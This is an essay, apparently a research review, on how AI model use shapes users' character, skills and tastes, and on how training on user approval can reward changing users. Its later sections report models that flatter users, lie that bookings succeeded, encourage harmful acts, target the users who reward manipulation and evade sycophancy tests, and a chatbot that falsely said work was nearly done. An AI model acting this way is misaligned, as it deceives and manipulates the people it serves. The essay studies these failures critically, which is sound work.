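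Joan's year wasn't wasted. She noticed twenty times that she owed somebody an apology, which many people never manage. If she would otherwise have been too embarrassed to write, the drafts helped her start, and Aristotle says nobody can become good without doing good acts. The drafts also gave her twenty decent apologies to learn from. The Confucian tradition gives such examples more weight. *Rituals and Machines* describes how, in that tradition, people cultivate virtue partly by following shared forms of courteous behaviour and adapting them to each relationship. On that view, Joan could learn much more from a well-made apology by reworking it for Carol than by pasting it in.

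Ruth could also fail to learn. By the tenth apology, she may know which answers get her the draft fastest and give those without thinking. Or she may answer the questions thoughtfully every time but never think of them unless the assistant asks, so that her consideration still comes at the suggestion of another. Her practice has worked if, by December, she asks herself the questions before she opens the app.

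The subject of the questions also matters. Tay and colleagues suggest asking how the user feels, among other things. Adams's worry applies to that question, because an apology that Ruth treats as an exercise in becoming a better person is mostly about Ruth. Asking Ruth how her friend probably spent the evening might help more. The commentary reports no trial of either design, so the comparison rests on theory.

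### What if people don't have characters?

This account assumes that people have characters that practice can form. In the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used social psychology to argue that people mostly lack the broad, stable character that virtue ethics describes, which is known as the situationist objection. In one of the standard experiments behind it, run by John Darley and Daniel Batson in 1973, 40 seminary students crossed a campus to give a talk, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were running late. The students' kind of religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

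Honesty seems to vary with the situation too. Adams describes a very large study of moral education in American children aged about ten to fourteen, which found little correlation between honesty in one type of situation and honesty in another. A child who cheated on a test might be quite trustworthy with money. Harman concluded that there may be no character traits of the ordinary sort. Doris accepted narrower traits, such as being dependably brave at sea but not in front of an audience.

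Virtue ethicists often reply that they never expected virtue to be common. Burnyeat says we need to explain how some people resist temptation, not why others give in. So it is no surprise when most people in an experiment fail to act virtuously. But if hardly anyone becomes virtuous, a theory of how people do so gives little reason to worry about an ordinary user like Joan.

Another reply is that the experiments record what people do but not why. A child who lies to protect a friend but would never steal may be consistent by their own standards. Adams partly agrees with Doris. He points out that lying, stealing and cheating are wrong for different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and motives to avoid each. He also doubts that a soldier's bravery and a cancer patient's are the same trait.

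Single acts are also a poor measure of a person. Suppose that honesty on any two occasions correlates at only 0.2. If researchers average each person's honesty over 20 occasions and compare it with their average over 20 others, the expected correlation is

(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

People can differ quite reliably in how they behave over a year, even though nobody could predict what any of them will do on a particular day. But a virtue is supposed to be dependable every day, including when the person is running late.

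These replies defend virtue as an ideal and as a tendency that shows up over many acts. They give much less support to the idea that practice in one part of life improves the rest. A year of honest phone calls to clients may make Joan better at such calls but not at telling her brother the truth. The same limit narrows the deskilling argument. If an AI assistant wrote every apology for her, Joan might lose her skill at written apologies without becoming a less considerate person.

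If Harman and Doris are right, daily use of an assistant still matters because the assistant is part of the situation in which a person acts. Doris advises people to choose their situations carefully and not to count on their character. For example, someone whose spouse is away should decline a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague instead of trusting their willpower at the table. Joan's assistant is available every evening, whereas the seminary students were in a hurry for only one afternoon. When she has an awkward message to write, whether the assistant offers her a draft, a question or a compliment could affect what she does next, however good her character is.

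The two views predict different results if somebody changes the assistant. If Joan's behaviour depends mostly on her situation, her apologies should improve as soon as the assistant starts asking questions and get worse as soon as it stops. If practice forms character, the improvement should come slowly and remain after the assistant has gone. Researchers can't distinguish the two by observing people only while they use an assistant. They would have to take it away after some months and see how people apologise without it.

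## What users practise less, and more, when an assistant helps

Nobody seems to have run that trial on apologies, but researchers have tested parts of it. Some have measured how willing people are to make up after a quarrel once an assistant has taken their side, and others what people can still do alone after working with one. Most of these experiments find some harm, but daily users mostly say they have become more capable.

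### Being agreed with

Suppose Joan tells her brother that he is hopeless with money, he hangs up, and she wonders whether she was too harsh. Carol, who has known him for years, might say she was. An assistant has only Joan's account, and a sycophantic one will probably tell her that she was just being honest.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often AI models excuse users' bad behaviour. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong. On average, the eleven models tested told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

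The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. Those who read a supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 1.4 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

In a second experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The sycophantic version left them about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were much smaller than those for the imagined quarrels, perhaps because what people know about their own quarrels makes a chatbot's reply less persuasive.

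A half-point difference on a question about intentions may not change whether anyone calls to apologise. Everyone in the second experiment also talked to an AI, so part of the gap could exist because the other version made people more willing to apologise. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Joan's reluctance to apologise isn't a failing if she was right about her brother.

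More worryingly, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Someone whose judgement suffers from such advice therefore has little reason to notice or to go elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which might explain why people became less willing to make up. A follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people gives this explanation little support. After discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI, people blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral AI, and they were just as ready to take the other person's perspective. An AI's agreement may make people surer of themselves without making them think worse of the other person.

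These experiments each involved a single conversation. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to practice. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations about situations in which they had done, or were considering, something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The main comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral versions:

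| Outcome | Effect of sycophantic AI (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

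The fall in satisfaction was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. People saw others as much as before and felt about as well understood by them. But people in the sycophantic group felt better understood by humans than by the AI by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They may have started to find talking to friends more of an effort. A separate experiment with 592 people is consistent with this. After one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18).

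Intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong, was the outcome closest to character, and it did not change. If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 340 people, so an effect much larger than 0.15 is unlikely. Three weeks may be too short for a trait to change. The researchers measured satisfaction weekly, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the trial also can't show whether talking to AI of any kind lowers satisfaction.

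How much of this applies to Joan depends on how often her assistant flatters her. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 people who use Claude, the company's own assistant. The figures here come from a detailed summary in Chinese, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained a clearly sycophantic reply, and much of that gap came from the kinds of conversation they had. By September the shares had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own work on reducing sycophancy. At those rates, a user would get far less agreement than the people in the trial, although flattery too mild for a classifier to count as clear could still matter over a year.

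### Handing over the work

If Joan gives a task to an assistant, she gets less practice at the task itself. Trials involving non-moral skills show that this can measurably worsen people's later performance without AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils maths practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%. But in the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

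Adults can also learn less when an assistant helps. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without, and they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

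Losing an existing skill is different from failing to learn a new one. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were very experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

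None of this shows that anyone's character got worse. A pupil who can't solve an equation may care about maths as much as ever. The colonoscopy result is harder to classify, because finding adenomas takes patience and attention as well as a trained eye. The lower detection rate could mean that the doctors looked as carefully as before but had lost some skill, or that they had begun to hurry because they were used to the machine catching adenomas, which would be closer to a loss of conscientiousness.

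Delegation also affects who feels responsible for how a task gets done. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about three-quarters were honest when they had to give it explicit rules about what to report, but no more than 16% were when they only had to choose a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

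The most likely explanation is that choosing "profit" lets people benefit from a lie without having to tell or even specify it. Joan could do something similar by asking the assistant to "get this client to pay by Friday". The draft might then mention a solicitor the firm has never hired. Joan wouldn't have invented that claim, and she may not examine it closely.

This experiment tests honesty directly, so it bears on character more than a maths exam does. However, it only shows what people do while they delegate, and the obvious reading is that the situation made cheating easier. The researchers did not test whether people who had delegated for months became less honest when they went back to reporting their own die rolls. If lost practice weakens virtue, those people would be less honest than before, whereas if only the situation matters, their honesty would return to about 95% at once.

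### Do people start to talk like machines?

In August 2026, news reports warned that people who deal with chatbots may start to act like robots. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, traces the claim to a paper by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues in the journal *AI & Society*. The paper is theoretical and had no participants. It concerns robots and AI agents in customer service, such as in shops and healthcare, not assistants like ChatGPT.

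The paper's argument starts from people's instinct to mirror whoever they are talking to. Because a customer-service system responds best to clear, predictable messages, customers drop some of their quirks to get a better response. Over many encounters, they come to see themselves a little more as the system treats them. The researchers call the result "robotoid humanness".

The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that people adapt to a machine while they are using it, is easy to believe. WildChat users, for instance, settled on their phrasing within a few conversations. But people have less need to adapt to an assistant than to a phone menu, because an assistant can handle a rambling message full of typing errors.

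The second claim is that people keep the adapted manner when they talk to other people again. The paper offers no new evidence for this, although the headlines depend on it. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by having some people give an assistant terse commands for a month while others converse with it politely, then recording each person talking to a stranger and counting the greetings, questions and interruptions.

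Some users describe a change in the other direction. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American healthcare worker who gets 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses said that AI had taken over much of the documentation, and added, "I have more patience with nurses." Another person said that AI had "modeled emotional intelligence" for them. The healthcare worker seems to have become more patient because they had more time, whereas the other person learned by example. People can presumably learn good manners from AI if they can learn bad ones. Both accounts are self-reported anecdotes, though, and the healthcare worker's doesn't include the nurses' opinion.

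### Using an assistant on purpose

*Wellbeing and AI use* draws on one of the few surveys to ask directly whether people use an assistant deliberately or out of habit. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*. In March, 86% said their use of AI was a deliberate choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% said they sometimes reached for it out of habit. The overlap between these groups would make sense if people choose to use an assistant in general and then sometimes open it without thinking.

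Anthropic combined such answers into an intentionality score from 1 to 5. The average rose with age, from 3.54 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over, 虎嗅网 reports. The overall score had not changed significantly by September, but people agreed less with two of the statements it was based on, that they controlled their use and that it was a considered choice. This would fit with a habit forming, but a drop on two statements out of several is weak evidence.

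People with higher intentionality scores also rated their lives better on all four of Anthropic's measures. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge (knowing what one thinks and why), 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Minutes spent, days active and number of conversations on the Claude app were almost unrelated to any of the four.

A correlation of 0.36 means that intentionality accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge, since 0.36² ≈ 0.13. The true link could be stronger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) puts the questionnaire's internal consistency, which measures how well answers to related questions agree, at only 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. Inconsistent answers hide part of any real relationship. If both scales had a consistency of 0.65, the correlation without that noise would be

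0.36 / √(0.65 × 0.65) ≈ 0.55

But some people give themselves high marks for everything, which creates correlations where none exist. When the researchers allowed for this tendency, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up fairly well and the other two weakened.

Even a solid correlation would not show which factor causes the other. Using an assistant deliberately might help people know what they want. Anthropic suggests the reverse is also possible, since people who know what they want will find it easier to decide when to ask. Likewise, feeling cut off from others may lead people to open the assistant by reflex when they could have called a friend.

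### The fall in felt capability

Of the four measures, only capability changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The score for the statement about building new knowledge and skills fell the most, by 0.12 points. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were still improving, but more slowly than before. In March, 88% had said they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier, a pace that is hard to keep up.

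Among 18- to 24-year-olds, capability fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall figure. A quarter of people that age described at least one skill that had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. These results fit the worry that assistants do most harm to people who are still learning, as the maths trial suggests, but other explanations fit about as well. For example, many young people start a course or a job in September, and a first week among more experienced colleagues can make them feel less capable.

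Anthropic did not survey a comparison group of young adults who don't use Claude. If they had also felt less capable in September, by 0.20 points, only 0.07 of the 0.27-point decline could be attributed to the assistant. Anthropic also found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the decline.

The sample is also narrow. Only 28% of the March participants answered again, and those who dropped out may have changed differently from those who stayed. 凤凰网 describes the participants as active, paying users, so the sample probably includes few people whom the assistant had disappointed. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University whom Faisal cites, criticised Anthropic for writing its own questions when validated scales were available. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the company's conflict of interest but said that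 the results matched his own observations. The conflict is real, but it is unlikely to explain the finding that Anthropic's youngest customers feel less capable, which is bad publicity for the company.

### Feeling capable and being capable

Users are mostly positive about their own skills. Anthropic interviewed 535 of its survey participants on the subject, and 虎嗅网 reports that 80% named at least one skill they had gained or improved, such as learning quickly, analysing problems or making decisions. However, 29% had handed a skill to the AI, and 15% said a skill had declined, often while another improved. The declining skills included programming, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory.

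People reported both gaining and giving up the same skill. Of 125 remarks about writing code line by line, 31% described it as newly gained, 32% as handed over to the assistant and 17% as declining. Anthropic thinks this depends on where people started, with beginners now doing some programming for the first time and experienced programmers no longer practising it.

Many of these gains depend on the assistant. Anthropic judged that 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of descriptions of improved skills. People who said a skill had declined did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did, perhaps because they could still get the work done. Anthropic suggests that people have started to count the AI's abilities as their own.

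The same blurring appears in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the spring of 2025, the researchers, from Google and a firm called Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around you.

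Some participants reported concrete results. A father in Singapore used AI to learn which questions to ask about support for his autistic son, and felt able to judge whether the clinicians knew their job. Charmaine, also in Singapore, credited AI with better emails, higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. "My colleagues actually say that I speak differently," she told the researchers. If that's accurate, what she practised with an assistant carried over into conversations without one.

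Other users kept their sense of agency even after an assistant failed them. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it. She believed AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%, partly by helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. If she is right about what the AI contributed, that benefit outweighs one ruined evening.

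It is hard for users to know whether their feeling of greater agency is justified. Sheilagh, a musician early in her career, said that AI gives people "the type of reassurance that we need". Reassurance can help someone to finish a song. But sycophantic models also reassured people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and those people trusted the model more and became less willing to make up after a quarrel. A feeling of greater agency could come from real progress or from a flattering assistant, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

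The people with the most chaotic lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and little support from family or friends, relied on a chatbot as trainer, nutritionist and adviser. She may have gained most because she had the least help before. But people tend to take up new tools in a crisis, and crises often ease anyway, so some of the improvement might have happened without the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 people, all chosen because they used AI heavily, so the study can show how such gains feel but not how common or real they are. The researchers also warn that an immediate boost to people's sense of agency may not turn into lasting ability.

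The trials and the interviews don't really contradict each other, because the trials measured what people can do alone and the interviews recorded how capable people feel with the assistant at hand. The two can differ widely. In the Turkish schools, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, yet they didn't think they had learned less. The father in Singapore cares about whether his son gets good support, and it makes little difference how much of the knowledge is in his own head. It would matter more to a doctor whose software fails halfway through an examination, or to Joan when her brother turns up at the door.

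Several participants worried about losing skills. Travis, an American who was delighted with how AI improved his data analysis, was about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum when he told himself to do it in his head, because he was "getting dumb". An Israeli lawyer who reviews contracts with AI told Anthropic about a fear of losing the ability to read alone. People who notice the problem can practise on purpose, as Travis did, though their own sense of getting dumber or cleverer is a poor measure of their ability.

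People can also practise more when an assistant helps. Anthropic interviewed 578 participants about their relationships, and almost half said that AI had changed nothing. But 8% used it to prepare for conversations and 10% to handle their feelings or understand other people, while 7% had begun to turn to AI instead of asking someone for help. If Joan rehearses with the assistant what to say to her brother and then rings him, she has a difficult conversation that she might otherwise have avoided, whereas she avoids it if she just sends him a message the assistant wrote. Both uses could take twenty minutes and look identical in a usage log, which may be one reason why the amount of use predicted so little.

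## Why training on user approval can reward changing the user

Suppose Joan gives a thumbs-up when an assistant helps her rehearse a call to her brother, and another when it writes him a message instead. The developer gets the same signal both times. It then trains the next version to earn more thumbs-ups, and Joan uses and rates that version for months.

Training on user approval creates a feedback loop. Developers train models on users' ratings and on whether users return the next day, or use these signals to choose which model to release. The new model affects what users want and expect, and the same users then supply the next round of signals. Even if developers only want to please users, they could end up rewarding a model for making users easier to please.

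*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes half of this loop at Meta. Users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to write more of them. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts got 28% more of them than the ordinary version. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and 2.8% of its replies contained the word "bye", up from 0.7%. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so training on hearts had partly taught the chatbot to end chats.

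That failure is easy to spot. It would be harder to notice a chatbot that earned more hearts because its users' tastes had changed.

### What "what the user wants" can mean

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem in mathematical form. In the standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions, each action a takes the world from a state s to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The AI should choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. R stands for what the user wants, and it never changes.

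Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the user's current preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward, R_θ, depends on θ, so the same person can value the same reply more in December than in January. The AI's actions also affect the next θ. "Maximise what the user wants" therefore has no single meaning until someone decides which θ to use when scoring each reply.

Suppose an assistant could treat Joan in two ways for 30 days. Policy A serves her present tastes and earns 0.6 a day. Policy B earns 0.5 a day for five days while it shifts her tastes, then 0.9 a day for serving the new ones:

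A: 30 × 0.6 = 18

B: 5 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.9 = 25

B scores higher on Joan's daily ratings, all of which are sincere. But judged by her original tastes, each of the last 25 days is worth only 0.2, so B's total is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, less than half of A's.

The numbers don't show whether B harmed her. It may have taught her to prefer reassurance to frank advice, or to appreciate blunt criticism of her letters, which she would have hated in January. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, the influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same.

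They compare eight readings of what the user wants. Applied to Joan, the readings disagree about which policy to choose:

| Whose tastes score the replies | Choice for Joan | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's at the time | B, by 25 to 18 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Joan's at the end of the month | B, by at least 22.5 to 18 | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Joan's at the start | A, by 18 to 7.5 | Holds her to old tastes she may have good reason to drop |
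| Those she would have had with no assistant | A, if they would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Joan's at the time, but the assistant must not alter them | A | May rule out nearly everything useful |
| Joan's at the time, looking only one step ahead | A on the first day | Overlooks later costs, such as lost trust |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
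| Every possible set, each of which must favour the assistant over none | Possibly neither | Often permits only doing nothing |

Scoring the assistant by Joan's starting tastes means it gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can still lead the assistant to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man also named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that served only his starting ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he became.

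Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight readings either allows influence that people might reject or is too cautious to be practical. Which version of a person should count, as they change over time, is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

The choice also depends on how many days are scored. After n days, where n is at least 5, A has earned 0.6n and B has earned 0.9n − 2. A is still ahead after six days, but B leads by 4.3 to 4.2 after seven. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case with two sets of tastes, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the new tastes allow a higher average reward than the old ones could, then over a long enough period, changing the user's tastes will earn a higher score when rewards are judged by the tastes the user has at the time.

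### What people approve of

In real use, people seem to approve of some exchanges that could work against them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model used a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", to rate each relevant conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard with only four levels.

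For value judgements, "severe" means that a user systematically hands moral decisions to the assistant, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe and about 1 in 70 are mild. At those rates, someone who started 235 conversations a year, the average for ChatGPT data donors, would have a severe one about every nine years and a mild one about three times a year. But the risk is uneven, because these conversations mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions.

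Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. But it was still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Users can't take harm into account in a rating if they haven't noticed it by then.

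A high rating doesn't show that anyone was harmed. People who ask for a verdict on their partner may simply be pleased to get one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked for their own view. Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may really want to defer to the assistant.

Developers also don't have to train directly on users' ratings. The researchers took a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so the scoring model apparently didn't favor them the way users did.

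OpenAI used ratings more directly in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before release, some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it followed the users' feedback and released the update.

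The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. It could react quickly because the change was sudden and easy to see. If the change had come in twenty small steps, each version would have seemed much like the last, and users would have had time to get used to it.

### What models learn from approval

Researchers can test the incentive more directly by training a model on approval from simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other AI models played the users and gave the ratings.

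The trained model learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. In the test closest to policy B, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and later gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. It therefore got part of its reward by changing what users did before they rated it.

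In the therapy conversations, training had this effect even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy barely detected the problem. When the researchers used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

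These users were artificial, and the researchers wrote the rules that made them approve of bad behaviour. The researchers themselves call the smoking set-up unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn in training if some people reward manipulation, but it can't measure how many people do.

Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy doesn't come from training on user approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), however, argues that flaws in human feedback can bias the learned reward towards agreement, and finds that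 this bias predicts the direction in which a model's behaviour will change.

Both can be right, because the tilt towards agreeable replies seems to differ between sets of ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferred and rejected replies in three large collections of human ratings. Overall, people favoured the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often when the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, they preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 2 points. A developer's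 choice of raters may therefore matter more than the use of ratings itself.

### Does anything reward change over months?

Policy B may be out of reach for an ordinary assistant, because most training scores a single reply or a short conversation. Training of that kind would choose A, which scores 0.6 on the first day to B's 0.5, and would never discover that B later reaches 0.9. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their model over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this result to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

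The objection is sound, but it doesn't cover influence that wins approval immediately. Flattery, for example, can earn a thumbs-up within seconds. If users also develop a taste for flattery, they will change even though training didn't reward the change. The incentive to change users matters because it determines whether training would favor ways of changing them that lower approval at first.

Developers also judge models over longer periods than training covers. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT. One version of the April 2025 update did better in tests because its users returned more often. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of that investigation, describes an earlier warning in March, when OpenAI's leaders began to receive emails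 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A developer looking only at return rates would count such users as a success.

Return rates are harder to use in training itself, because retention is much harder to predict from particular replies, Han and colleagues warn. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The odds of being active were 8% higher for each extra ten percentage points of replies with a heart. But people who already like a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and stay, so training for hearts may do little to keep anyone.

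Product tests could more plausibly reward changing the user. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Because these are social chatbots, their developers aimed for engagement more openly than the maker of a general assistant might. Training scored one reply at a time, but Meta then compared each new model with the old one in a seven-day test on real users. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement, and the largest increase in how much active users engaged was 19.4%.

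With the invented numbers for Joan, seven days is just long enough for B to win. A company could therefore select a model for its effects on users over a week, even if it trained the model only on single replies. The engagement figures don't show that this happened at Meta, because people also use a chatbot more when it is more enjoyable to talk to.

Selection of this kind is also weak. Suppose that candidate models differ at random in how far they shift users' tastes, with a standard deviation of s, and that this trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the test result. The better of two random candidates beats the average by about 0.56 standard deviations. Each choice between two candidates then moves the trait by

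0.3 × 0.56 × s ≈ 0.17s

After eight releases, each built on the last winner, the total drift is about 1.35s, only slightly more than the ordinary difference between two candidates. However, the drift keeps going in one direction, even if nobody intends it.

Longer tests could also protect users. If people who enjoyed flattery in March feel cheated by May and leave, the return rate will fall, even though the flattery earned a thumbs-up in March. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later loses users' trust. But a return rate penalises only influence that people come to resent, so Joan will keep coming back if B leaves her content with her new tastes.

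Memory gives a model more ways to influence a particular person. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly. But memory doesn't lengthen the period over which training scores a model. An assistant may remember a user's quarrel from March, but training won't reward it for how the user feels in June unless the developer trains it on months of linked conversations.

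Ordinary training therefore probably creates a weak incentive to change users over months. The incentive is probably somewhat stronger when developers decide which model to release, and it would grow if they learned to train directly on whether users return.

### Many users and a few models

Advisers have always influenced the people who consult them, but there used to be a great many advisers. Suppose each adviser leans in a random direction by a typical amount b, and each advises the same number of people. With 1,000 advisers, the leans mostly cancel, and the average lean across the population is typically b/√1000, or about a thirtieth of b. With three advisers, it is typically b/√3, more than half of b. If all three lean the same way, the average is about b.

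OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and acknowledges that "a single default can't capture every preference". The April update reached those users in two days. If a default changed the mind of one user in a thousand, it would affect half a million people.

The best evidence that the models lean in the same direction is still the brief shift towards personal focus that Rahman and colleagues found with all three assistants. Similar shifts would be unlikely if each model leaned in a random direction.

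People can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose two people rate the importance of success at 3 and 7 out of 10. If an assistant raises both ratings by half a point, they are as far apart as before. They converge only if it pulls both ratings towards the same point, such as 5, moving them to 3.4 and 6.6. The trials on values and opinions mostly compared group averages, which can't distinguish a shared shift from convergence. To detect convergence, researchers would have to measure whether the spread of people's answers narrowed.

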